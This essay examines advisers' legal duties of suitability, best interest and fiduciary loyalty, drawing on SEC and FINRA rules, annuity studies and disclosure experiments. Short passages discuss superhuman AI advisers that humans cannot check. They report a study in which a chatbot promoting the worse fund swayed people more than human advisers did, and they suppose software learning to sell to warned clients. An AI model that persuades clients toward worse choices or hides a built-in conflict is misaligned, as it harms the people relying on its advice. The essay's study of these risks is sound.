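# Suitability and best-interest duties for advisers who know far more than their clients

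## What the rules for expert advisers try to protect

Professional advisers, such as financial advisers and doctors, usually owe the people they advise more than a shopkeeper owes a customer. Depending on the country and the profession, they may have to recommend only what suits the client or patient, avoid putting their own gain first, disclose payments that might sway their advice, or obtain informed consent. Legislators and courts developed these duties because the people being advised have to make decisions despite knowing much less than their advisers.

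### Buying what one cannot judge

A shopper can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but cannot judge some purchases even afterward. Darby and Karni (1973) named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The standard survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), defines them as goods where the expert knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it without a new engine.

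Clients' ignorance leaves room for three abuses. The expert can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in more than knowledge, but the gap is consistent with experts overtreating patients who know less.

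A laboratory version of the problem shows what is at stake. In the game that Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran, a customer has a big problem or a small one with equal probability, and a cure is worth 10. The expert can tell which it is. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures both problems; a cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small one. If nobody can hold the expert to anything, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the full price *p*. The customer, expecting this, can count on a cure half the time:

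½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

A customer who stays away gets 1.6, so the highest whole-number price at which anyone will come in is 3. At that price, the customer gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1. Honest treatment would have given them a combined 6 on average (4 for a big problem and 8 for a small one), so half the value is lost.

In Erlei's experiment, people did better than the theory predicts, because some experts were honest and customers trusted experts more readily than it assumes. Making experts liable for a failed cure improved results, but letting customers verify which treatment they got did not.

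Liability is hard to apply to much professional advice. A sound investment can lose money and a poor one can do well in a rising market, so the result alone doesn't show whether the adviser was at fault. Clients therefore judge advisers by other signs. In the choice experiment *First Impressions Matter*, people more often followed advisers who gave good advice first and bad advice later, and they also relied on professional credentials. An adviser can exploit first impressions by starting with easy topics. Reuter and Schoar (2024) add in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* that households who know little about finance are the most likely to benefit from advice and the least likely to notice misconduct.

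### Disloyal advice and mistaken advice

Take a retiree with $200,000 to invest, and an adviser who can offer two funds with the same risks and the same prospects before fees. Fund A charges 0.2% a year. Fund B charges 1.2% and passes 1% to the adviser as a commission, which is a payment from the seller of a product to the person who recommends it. If the investments grow by 5% a year before fees, the money grows by 4.8% in A and 3.8% in B. After 20 years the retiree has:

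- in Fund A, $200,000 × 1.048²⁰ ≈ $511,000
- in Fund B, $200,000 × 1.038²⁰ ≈ $422,000

The difference is about $89,000. Roughly $58,000 of it went to the adviser in yearly payments, and the rest is growth those payments would have earned if left invested. Yet the retiree in Fund B has more than doubled the money and may well be grateful.

The adviser may have recommended B to earn the commission. A reason like this to recommend something other than what is best for the client is a conflict of interest, and giving in to it is disloyalty. Or the adviser may sincerely but mistakenly believe that B's managers will earn back their fee. That is incompetence, and it costs the retiree the same $89,000.

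Advisers often seem to believe in their own bad advice. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared the personal portfolios of a large sample of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers typically invested as they recommended, trading often and buying expensive, actively managed funds because of their recent gains. Their net returns were about as bad as their clients', at −3% a year. They kept holding such funds after leaving the industry, so it is unlikely that they held them only to impress customers.

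In *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) also found that advisers made some trades that served only themselves, though differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned. Commissions may still be partly to blame when advisers' beliefs are sincere, since a firm that depends on commissions may well hire and train people who believe in costly funds. Still, a rule aimed only at conflicts of interest would miss much of the harm. Reuter and Schoar similarly criticize the research literature for concentrating on conflicts when mistaken beliefs can matter equally.

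In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divides an adviser's obligations into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Under the duty of loyalty, advisers must not put their own interests ahead of the client's, and must either remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to consent. The duty of care covers competence and diligence. It requires advisers to find out about the client's finances, experience and goals, to investigate an investment before recommending it, and to have reasonable grounds for thinking it serves the client.

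Telling the retiree about the 1% commission bears on loyalty. It does nothing about an adviser who would have recommended Fund B for free.

### The ladder of duties

The duties form a ladder, on which each rung asks more of the adviser than the one below. The exact wording differs between countries and, in America, between brokers and investment advisers, but the general pattern is this:

| Rung | What it demands | What the retiree's adviser must do |
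|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | The seller must not deceive the buyer about the product. | Say nothing false about Fund B. There is no need to bring up Fund A. |
| Suitability duty | The adviser must recommend only what fits the client's circumstances, even if something better exists. | Learn the retiree's finances, aims and attitude to risk. Fund B fits them as well as Fund A does, so the adviser may recommend it. |
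| Best-interest duty | The adviser must not put personal interests ahead of the client's when recommending. | Weigh the costs, and leave the commission out of the choice. Nothing but cost separates the funds, so the answer is Fund A. |
| Fiduciary duty | The adviser must serve the client with loyalty and care throughout the relationship. | Recommend Fund A, remove or disclose any conflict, and keep watch over the investment if the relationship continues. |

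The $89,000 depends on whether the adviser must meet a best-interest standard or only a suitability standard. A suitability standard would have protected the retiree from a wild bet on a single mining company, but it doesn't stop an adviser from recommending the needlessly expensive one of two acceptable funds.

The two strictest standards, the best-interest rule for brokers and the fiduciary duty of investment advisers, are more alike. *Handle with Care* (Mirko, Spenner and Mack, 2024) reports the view of SEC staff that they generally lead to similar results for ordinary investors. The best-interest duty applies to a recommendation, which is a communication that the law treats as a call to act, while the fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship. How much the fiduciary duty requires depends on the service. The SEC explains that an adviser who charges a continuing fee to look after a portfolio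 must monitor it, but one who draws up a single plan for a single fee probably need not.

Real funds are rarely as alike as A and B, and neither of the two strictest standards requires an adviser always to recommend the cheapest. The SEC allows an adviser to recommend a costlier investment if its other features outweigh the cost, such as a private equity fund for an experienced client who can bear the risk and lacks that kind of asset. An adviser who picked the cheapest product without further analysis would breach the duty. So if Fund B offered something that Fund A lacked, the adviser could defend recommending it, and the regulator would need someone who understands funds to judge whether that defence was reasonable.

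Having the retiree sign a form that mentions the 1% would not fully protect the adviser. Under the SEC's interpretation, full disclosure and informed consent keep the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the adviser still has a separate duty to give advice in the client's best interest. The retiree can consent to an adviser who earns commissions and still have a complaint if Fund B was bad advice.

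### What consent requires

People in medicine have thought about consent for longer and in more detail than people in finance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by a person capable of deciding. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divide it into seven elements, which a second encyclopedia article, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists as competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision and an authorization. On their list, the client must understand both the recommendation and the disclosed facts.

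Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Even after a plain explanation, many people who join medical trials do not understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge rather than to treat them. Some philosophers think consent is valid only if the person understands what she is authorizing. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* takes this view. Other philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

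The SEC takes a middle course on client consent. An adviser does not have to show that a particular client understood a disclosure, but cannot rely on the client's consent if the adviser knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand. Some conflicts are too complicated to explain to an ordinary investor. In those cases, the adviser must change their own incentives, either by eliminating the conflict or by reducing it until it can be explained.

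Consent also requires freedom to refuse. A threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees invalidates her consent. Medical ethicists have usually also rejected a patient's consent to join his own doctor's study if he has good reason to fear that refusing would worsen his care. A retiree who has never heard of Fund A is not threatened, but he can choose only between Fund B and nothing, which leaves him little freedom.

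Why should an adviser who knows better need the client's agreement? A character in Plato's *Laws* mocks the doctor who stops to educate a patient, since the patient only wants to get well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven modern replies, two of which matter most here. The first is that requiring consent protects patients, who care more about their own good than any doctor does, usually know more about it, and need a defence against overconfident experts. The second is that it respects autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives. Autonomy explains, as protection cannot, why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when the refusal endangers the patient.

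If an adviser were nearly always right, a client's veto would protect against fewer mistakes and block more good advice. The Encyclopedia raises the case of future patients who refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. The argument from autonomy would still apply even if the adviser were never wrong, but only if the client had some grasp of what the choice was about.

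How much a client needs to understand depends on what they are agreeing to. A retiree who accepts a single recommendation, such as buying Fund A, has to understand that fund, its cost and the alternatives. If the retiree instead lets the adviser buy and sell at will, they have to understand the aims of the arrangement, the limits on the adviser's power, how the adviser is paid and how to end the arrangement.

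Ethicists and lawyers are wary of the second kind when it is very broad. Bioethicists usually object to a patient giving a doctor carte blanche, though they mind less if the patient can take back control at any time. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of American common law that the SEC quotes, similarly states that a broad release from an agent's duties is unlikely to bind the client, who cannot foresee how the agent might exploit it, whereas consent to a specific transaction gives the client "a focused opportunity to assess risks". The SEC accordingly rejects any blanket waiver of conflicts, however sophisticated the client, so an adviser who is allowed to make the client's decisions still owes the duty that comes with them.

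### When no human can check the adviser

The retiree cannot assess the adviser, but this is tolerable partly because other people can. Another adviser, a regulator or an expert witness could spot the problem with Fund B in a minute. Courts likewise judge doctors largely by professional custom, meaning what competent doctors ordinarily do.

A superhuman adviser would remove that support. Such an adviser is an AI whose advice in some field is better than any human expert's, so no human can reliably check it. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral adviser better informed than any human moral expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) argues that some solutions will be too technical, or will span too many disciplines, for any one person to verify in full.

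Being better than people at a task is different from being beyond their ability to check, and the definition requires both. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the fees on Funds A and B, no matter who or what calculated them first, but they can't confirm a forecast that one mix of assets will serve this retiree best over 20 years in the same way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that AI systems might make such answers easier to check by producing evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can verify, even when people could not have found the answer themselves.

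Many people already take advice from AI. About half the respondents in the survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) had used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for personal finance, and the advice broadly matched what economic theory recommends for saving and investing over a lifetime. But checking such advice is harder than it sounds, even when the choice is easy. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of them plainly better, much like Fund A and Fund B. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing its interest did not weaken the effect. Human advisers with a financial incentive influenced people less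 than the chatbot did.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports more generally that people cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough to benefit fully from it. Decisions improved when the person and the AI judged a case separately and a tiebreaker settled disagreements, but not when the humans were no more accurate than a coin flip. That exception could matter a good deal for a superhuman adviser.

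Clients who cannot evaluate advice may still be able to understand the objective behind it. When Erlei put language models in the expert's role in a laboratory market, the market generally became less efficient and the experts' side took more of the gains. When human experts could choose the model's objective and customers could see the choice, the market did better than one with humans alone. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden. Customers in that game had to know the model's objective, but they did not have to understand its diagnosis. Outside a laboratory, somebody would have to confirm that the stated objective was the real one.

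Rules for human advisers also combine parts that require someone to understand the advice with parts that don't. A person has to understand investments to decide whether Fund B was a reasonable recommendation, but an inspector enforcing a ban on the 1% commission only has to find out who paid whom. We can therefore ask which parts of each rule depend on somebody understanding the advice, and whether that person is the client, another professional or a regulator.

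## American duties of brokers and investment advisers

American law distinguishes investment advisers, who sell advice, usually for a fee, from brokers, who carry out trades, usually for a commission, and recommend investments along the way. Advisers have been fiduciaries for decades, but until 2020 most brokers only had a duty to recommend suitable investments to their customers. Some people are licensed as both and may act as a client's adviser on one account and as their broker on another. The SEC expects them to explain which role applies, because the role determines their duties and how much the client's consent can change those duties.

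### The fiduciary duty of investment advisers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Courts inferred a fiduciary duty from those words, though the Act does not define one. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), concerned a newsletter that sold monthly stock tips to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the publishers bought a stock, recommended it as a long-term investment, and sold their own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. They did not tell subscribers about these trades, a practice traders call scalping.

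The SEC asked only for an order requiring the publishers to disclose the practice in future. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the publishers meant to harm anyone or that any subscriber had lost money. The evidence did not show that the tips were unsound. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, concluding that Congress had wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might bias an adviser, consciously or unconsciously.

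The publishers also argued that they honestly believed in their tips. The Court thought this was irrelevant. Someone who profits from a brief jump in price has a reason to choose stocks that will jump, and judges cannot separate that reason from the adviser's other motives. Subscribers were entitled to know about it and decide for themselves whether the adviser was also serving his own interests. The rule is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector with the trading records can establish that the publishers scalped without knowing whether any of the six stocks was a good buy.

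In 1940, investment advisers described a stricter standard to Congress. The president of their main association testified that the profession's founders had agreed to do no other business that might bias their judgement, and to live entirely on fees disclosed in advance. Under that standard, clients would have few conflicts to consent to. The law instead allows an adviser to keep a conflict and disclose it, leaving the client to decide whether to accept it.

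### What consent can and cannot do

A client's consent to a conflict of interest is informed only if the adviser has disclosed the conflict specifically enough for the client to understand it and accept or reject it. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, advisers who disclose that they have "other clients" must also explain how they will handle conflicts between clients. They also cannot write that they "may" have a conflict when they already have it. The SEC took action against the Robare Group, which had told clients that it might receive a certain kind of payment when it already had an arrangement to receive it. Advisers can use "may" for a conflict that could arise later, but not to introduce a long list of possible conflicts that obscures the actual one.

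The disclosure "we may receive compensation from fund companies" would therefore be inadequate for the retiree choosing between Funds A and B. "Fund B pays us 1% of your money every year, and Fund A pays us nothing" would be much better. An adviser who has to write that sentence might well decide to give up the commission.

The SEC is less strict about how the client agrees and does not require a signature. Advisers must deliver a brochure describing their business and conflicts, and a client who then opens or keeps an account may have consented by doing so. A retiree who never read the brochure could therefore have given informed consent in the SEC's sense, though not in Beauchamp and Childress's.

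Clients can also agree to a narrower service, such as managing only their bonds or reviewing the portfolio every three months, provided the adviser has explained what that leaves out. But a contract cannot declare that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or waive any specific obligation under the Act. Some contracts contain hedge clauses, which try to excuse the adviser from liability. The SEC sees few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could lawfully use one to escape claims that an ordinary client cannot waive. Even if the small print preserves those claims, a client who reads the clause may wrongly conclude that suing is pointless.

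These duties already apply to robo-advisers, which are automated services that recommend or manage investments. In 2023 the SEC proposed special rules for conflicts of interest in predictive technology. It has since withdrawn them, but the general duty remains. Some of that duty would be easy to apply to a superhuman adviser. For example, a payment from a fund company is no harder to explain when the advice comes from software. A conflict hidden in the way a model was built would be much harder to explain. The SEC requires advisers to remove or reduce any conflict they cannot explain, but they can do this only if somebody has found the conflict.

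### FINRA's three suitability tests

Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body through which the brokerage industry regulates itself under the SEC's supervision. The rule known as FINRA's *2111. Suitability* took effect in 2012. Brokers must have a "reasonable basis to believe" that what they recommend is suitable, and the rule breaks this into three tests:

- Reasonable-basis suitability asks whether the investment would suit at least some investors. The broker must have studied it enough to understand its risks and rewards, and breaks the rule by recommending something without that understanding.
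- Customer-specific suitability asks whether it suits this customer, judged against a client profile that covers age, finances, tax status, aims, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.
- Quantitative suitability asks whether a series of trades is excessive when taken together, even if each trade looks reasonable alone.

The quantitative test deals with brokers who trade to generate commissions. Suppose a broker persuades the retiree to swap one respectable fund for another every few weeks, and the swaps cost $20,000 over a year. A $200,000 account then has to earn 10% before the retiree makes anything. FINRA sets no fixed limit, but it points to this ratio of costs to money invested and to how often the broker replaces the account's investments. An examiner can calculate both from account statements. Customer-specific suitability is harder to check, because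 the examiner has to judge how an investment is likely to behave and whether this customer could tolerate it.

A broker cannot disclaim these duties, and an ordinary customer cannot waive them. An institution can release the broker from the customer-specific test if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate the risks independently, both in general and for the particular trade, and the institution affirms that it is using its own judgement. In effect, FINRA lets clients give up protection only if they can check the advice. Even a large pension fund might be unable to check the advice of a superhuman adviser, and would then need the same protection as a retiree.

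### Regulation Best Interest

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study the gap between brokers' and advisers' duties and let it impose a fiduciary standard on brokers. SEC staff recommended a uniform fiduciary standard in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*. The SEC instead adopted a separate rule for brokers in 2019. FINRA's suitability rule no longer applies where the new rule does, so it now mainly matters for institutions and other customers who are not individuals investing for themselves or their households.

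*Regulation best interest*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a securities transaction or strategy. They must do so "without placing the financial or other interest" of the broker or the firm ahead of the customer's. Brokers comply by meeting four obligations: disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance.

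The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer in writing, by the time of the recommendation, that it is acting as a broker and what the customer will pay. The broker must also disclose any important limits on what it can recommend and all material facts about its conflicts of interest. The compliance obligation requires the firm to write and enforce policies for meeting the other obligations.

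The care obligation closely follows FINRA's three tests, but it replaces "suitable" with "best interest" and requires brokers to weigh costs as well as risks and rewards. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care explains what its staff expect. Brokers must always consider cost, including costs that never appear on a trade confirmation, such as exit charges. They should compare reasonable alternatives before settling on a recommendation, since a later comparison only justifies a choice already made. Comparing several versions of the same fund with different fee structures is probably not enough. If the customer's circumstances remain unclear despite a proper effort to learn them, the broker should generally decline to recommend anything.

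SEC staff also insist that individual professionals personally understand what they recommend and not rely solely on the firm's list of approved investments. A broker who passed on a superhuman AI adviser's recommendation without following the reasons well enough to understand the risks would therefore breach the duty, however good the AI's record.

The conflict obligation applies to the firm, and what it requires depends on how the conflict arises. In the examples below, a firm sells Fund B, the more expensive of the retiree's two funds.

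| Conflict | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict associated with a recommendation | Disclose it or eliminate it | The firm earns more when customers buy Fund B. |
| An incentive for the individual broker to put the broker's or the firm's interest first | Disclose it and take steps to reduce its influence | The broker personally receives part of the 1%. |
| A limited menu of products | Disclose the limits and prevent them from leading to self-serving recommendations | The firm sells only its own funds, including Fund B. |
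| Sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards for selling particular securities, or types of securities, within a limited period | Eliminate them | The firm offers a holiday to whoever sells the most of Fund B by the end of June. |

The brokers' rule makes no exception for client consent. The firm must cancel the sales contest even if the retiree is happy for the broker to win a holiday. It must also mitigate the incentive created by the broker's commission, even if the customer has read and accepted the disclosure about it. An investment adviser, by contrast, can usually keep a conflict if the client gives informed consent. The brokers' rule therefore depends less on what clients understand about conflicts than the adviser's fiduciary duty does, although people commonly rank the fiduciary duty higher.

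The ban on contests is also easy to enforce, because an examiner needs only the firm's pay records and internal memos. But it does not cover ordinary commissions, and a permanent bonus for selling Fund B falls under the vaguer duty to mitigate. The eCFR text does not define how much mitigation is enough. A firm might pay its brokers the same for either fund, or merely have a supervisor review large sales of Fund B, and these measures would differ greatly in how much they help clients.

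### Whether stricter duties change the advice

Two studies of annuities give the best evidence that legal duties affect what clients buy. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and can later pay them back as income. Annuities are complicated, and sellers often earn large commissions on them.

American states differ in whether their common law, or judge-made law, imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used those differences to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying out some time after purchase. They found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, compared with the full point a year that separates Funds A and B. A $200,000 investment earning 4.25% a year instead of 4% would be worth about $22,000 more after 20 years.

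The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. This finding gives some support to opponents of stricter rules, who have long warned that compliance costs would drive out advisers. The effect on clients depends on why firms stay away. A duty can raise the fixed cost of doing business, through lawyers and paperwork, which burdens good and bad advisers alike. It can also make poor advice specifically more expensive to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found evidence of both. When they simulated still stricter duties, the quality of advice kept improving.

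I trust the measured 0.25 points more than the simulations, which depend on the model being right about duties that nobody has yet imposed.

 The sales records also leave out anyone who found no adviser and bought nothing, so they cannot show whether those people were worse off.

The second study covers variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds chosen by the customer. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions on more expensive annuities. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. They then studied the period after April 2015, when the Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pensions, proposed to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts.

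Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Other causes, such as falling demand for annuities in general, could have contributed, but a general slump would not obviously hit the expensive products so much harder. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses. The Department of Labor had not yet issued its final rule, so the industry seems to have changed its behaviour in anticipation.

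Both research teams compared costs and returns across many sales, without having to decide whether any particular client received good advice. A regulator could assess a superhuman adviser in the same way, at least for outcomes that show up in the data within a few years.

### Why loyalty rules miss honest mistakes

Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar tested advice more directly in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). They had trained auditors visit financial advisers and pose as clients with different portfolios. Some auditors appeared to be chasing funds that had recently done well, some held a lot of their employer's stock, and some already had cheap, well-diversified index funds. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had the index funds.

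The auditors could observe only the recommendations, which could have come from advisers who wanted higher fees or from advisers who sincerely believed in active management. The Canadian advisers studied by Linnainmaa and colleagues seem to have been sincere, since they invested their own money as badly as their clients'. In a 2016 draft, the researchers added that the advisers would have done better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

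A duty of loyalty does little for the clients of such advisers. If the retiree's adviser has put personal savings into Fund B, the adviser can disclose the commission and truthfully add "I own this fund myself", which would make the recommendation more persuasive without improving it. Aligning the adviser's interests with the client's would not help either, because an adviser who owns the same fund already loses money when the client does.

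The duty of care is better suited to the problem. The SEC can bring some cases under the Advisers Act for simple negligence, without proving bad intent, and its staff treat the care obligations as an objective test. But it would be hard to call an adviser negligent if they had studied Fund B, compared it with alternatives and recorded plausible reasons for preferring it, particularly if many other advisers recommended similar funds. To find that adviser negligent, a regulator would have to decide that a common professional belief was unreasonable.

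Sincere error would be even harder to distinguish from disloyalty if the adviser were software. Linnainmaa and colleagues could tell them apart in human advisers by looking at how the advisers invested their own savings. An AI adviser has no portfolio to inspect, so investigators would need other evidence of why it favoured Fund B.

### Where the rules stand

Regulation Best Interest remains in force, and the eCFR text of August 2026 shows no amendment since 2019. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 included advisers' fiduciary duty and brokers' compliance with the regulation, which FINRA's 2026 oversight report also covered.

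The Department of Labor has had less success. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. The department tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have extended fiduciary duties to many one-off recommendations about retirement savings, including advice to move money out of a workplace pension plan. Two federal courts in Texas blocked the rule in July 2024, before it took effect, and the department abandoned its appeal in November 2025.

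The retiree's protection therefore depends on the product. A broker who recommends moving the $200,000 into Fund B must comply with Regulation Best Interest, because Fund B is a security. The regulation does not cover an insurance agent who recommends a traditional fixed annuity, which is not a security, so that agent is subject mainly to state insurance law.

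## Experiments on telling clients about a conflict of interest

American rules for advisers and brokers rely heavily on disclosure, on the assumption that a client who learns of a commission will trust the recommendation less and so choose better.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, argues that for disclosure to work, clients must be able to estimate how far the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it. They must also correct for any harm the disclosure itself causes. Over the past two decades, experimenters have tested these conditions, mostly with strangers and small sums of money, and found that they were often not met. Disclosure has worked better when it changed what advisers did before they gave any advice.

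### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students guess how much money was in six jars of coins. Some students played advisers and the rest played clients. For each jar:

1. The advisers examined the jar closely. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and the clients did not.
2. Each adviser wrote a suggested value for a client to read, then a private estimate, which earned a bonus if it was accurate.
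3. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each client.
4. The clients saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds and wrote down their own estimates.

Clients earned up to $5 for accuracy. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict, and their clients knew this. The other advisers earned more the further their client overestimated, up to $5.50 if the estimate was more than $5 too high. Half of the clients with these conflicted advisers were not told about the conflict, while the other half were told, in a bold note directly under the adviser's suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

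| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Clients who knew about the conflict departed further from the advice, but only by about $2.50 more, so their estimates were higher than those of clients who did not know about it. Their average estimate of $18.14 was close to the jars' actual average of $18.16 only by coincidence. Their individual estimates were further from the true values than those in either of the other groups.

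The task was flawed because most people undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes more accurate than honest advice. As a result, clients did about as well with an adviser whose conflict of interest was undisclosed as with an honest one. The fall in clients' earnings after disclosure also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A follow-up that Cain describes dealt with the first problem by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge fairly well. Advisers saw the prices of comparable houses and kept the same client for four rounds. Those in the disclosure group had to copy out by hand a statement of how they were paid. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, while those who disclosed the conflict went about $52,000 above. Clients again discounted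 the advice more after disclosure, but again not by enough. They earned $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 without disclosure, a statistically significant difference. Learning the true price of earlier houses did not noticeably help them.

One reason people correct too little is that a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a quiz with questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Before answering, each student saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied the number wanted them to guess too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

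The retiree's problem is harder than the students'. The retiree can work out that a 1% commission on $200,000 is $2,000 a year, but not how much that payment has swayed the adviser. Clients who distrust advice must also rely on their own judgement, which in the coin-jar experiment was based on a ten-second look at the jar. The client of a superhuman adviser would have little more to base a judgement on.

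### Moral licence and strategic exaggeration

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why warning clients about a conflict of interest can make the advice worse. The first is moral licence, the feeling that having done something good entitles one to behave a little worse afterward. Most advisers would feel guilty about misleading a client, but biased advice can seem fair once the client has been warned. The second is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice overstates it to compensate.

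Strategic exaggeration is a slightly odd idea, because an adviser who cared only about money should already have been exaggerating as much as was profitable, with or without disclosure. It makes more sense for an adviser who normally holds back but decides that the warning has changed how much exaggeration is needed. Software trained to maximise sales could do something similar without any sense of guilt, by learning which advice sells best to people who have just read a warning.

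The evidence for both causes is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports that advisers, when asked, did not expect clients to react drastically to disclosure, so they had little reason to exaggerate strategically. They also did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure.

Researchers have also become more cautious about moral licensing in general. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* pooled 91 studies and estimated a modest effect, which was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) covered more studies, with 115 experiments and 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when somebody was watching and essentially zero when nobody was. This suggests that the effect depends on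 how people think others see them rather than on a private sense of virtue.

It is unclear whether the coin-jar advisers count as having an audience. They were anonymous, but their clients did read the disclosure. The experimenters also required the disclosure, so the advisers earned little moral credit for being honest. If moral licence does depend on an audience, it should be a bigger problem when advisers meet clients in person than in an anonymous laboratory.

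### Students and professionals

In a direct replication of the house-price experiment, published in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed. The replication alone showed little or no effect on clients, but an analysis combining it with the original found that disclosure left them with less money. In another laboratory experiment, however, disclosure hurt the adviser and not the client, and there was no sign of moral licence or strategic exaggeration.

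Professional norms may explain part of the disagreement. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reports a series of studies, some with working advisers, in which disclosure reminded people how someone in their position ought to behave. Advice improved where the norm was to put clients first and got worse where self-interest was normal. Members of the public who played financial advisers tended to become more biased after disclosing a conflict, while those who played doctors tended to become less biased. Real professionals in both fields typically became less biased.

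This result favours disclosure, since most clients consult professionals, not students like those in the coin-jar experiments. But a reminder to put clients first can correct only a bias the adviser recognises, so it would not have changed the Canadian advisers' sincere belief in expensive funds.

### When advisers can decline the conflict

In the coin-jar study, the experimenters imposed the conflict of interest, and advisers could only decide how much to exaggerate. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared that situation with one in which advisers had a choice about the conflict.

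Their first experiment repeated the old design with a new task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. Clients saw only nine dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if the client guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. On average, advice was about 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and about 92 too high when advisers had to disclose it. Clients trusted the advice less after disclosure, but their guesses still went from an average of 14 dots too high to 100 too high.

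In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the client guessed accurately, which removed the conflict of interest, or $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average bias in advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Advice at least 100 dots too high | 27% | 8% |
| Clients who were right to within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |
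| Clients' average earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 |

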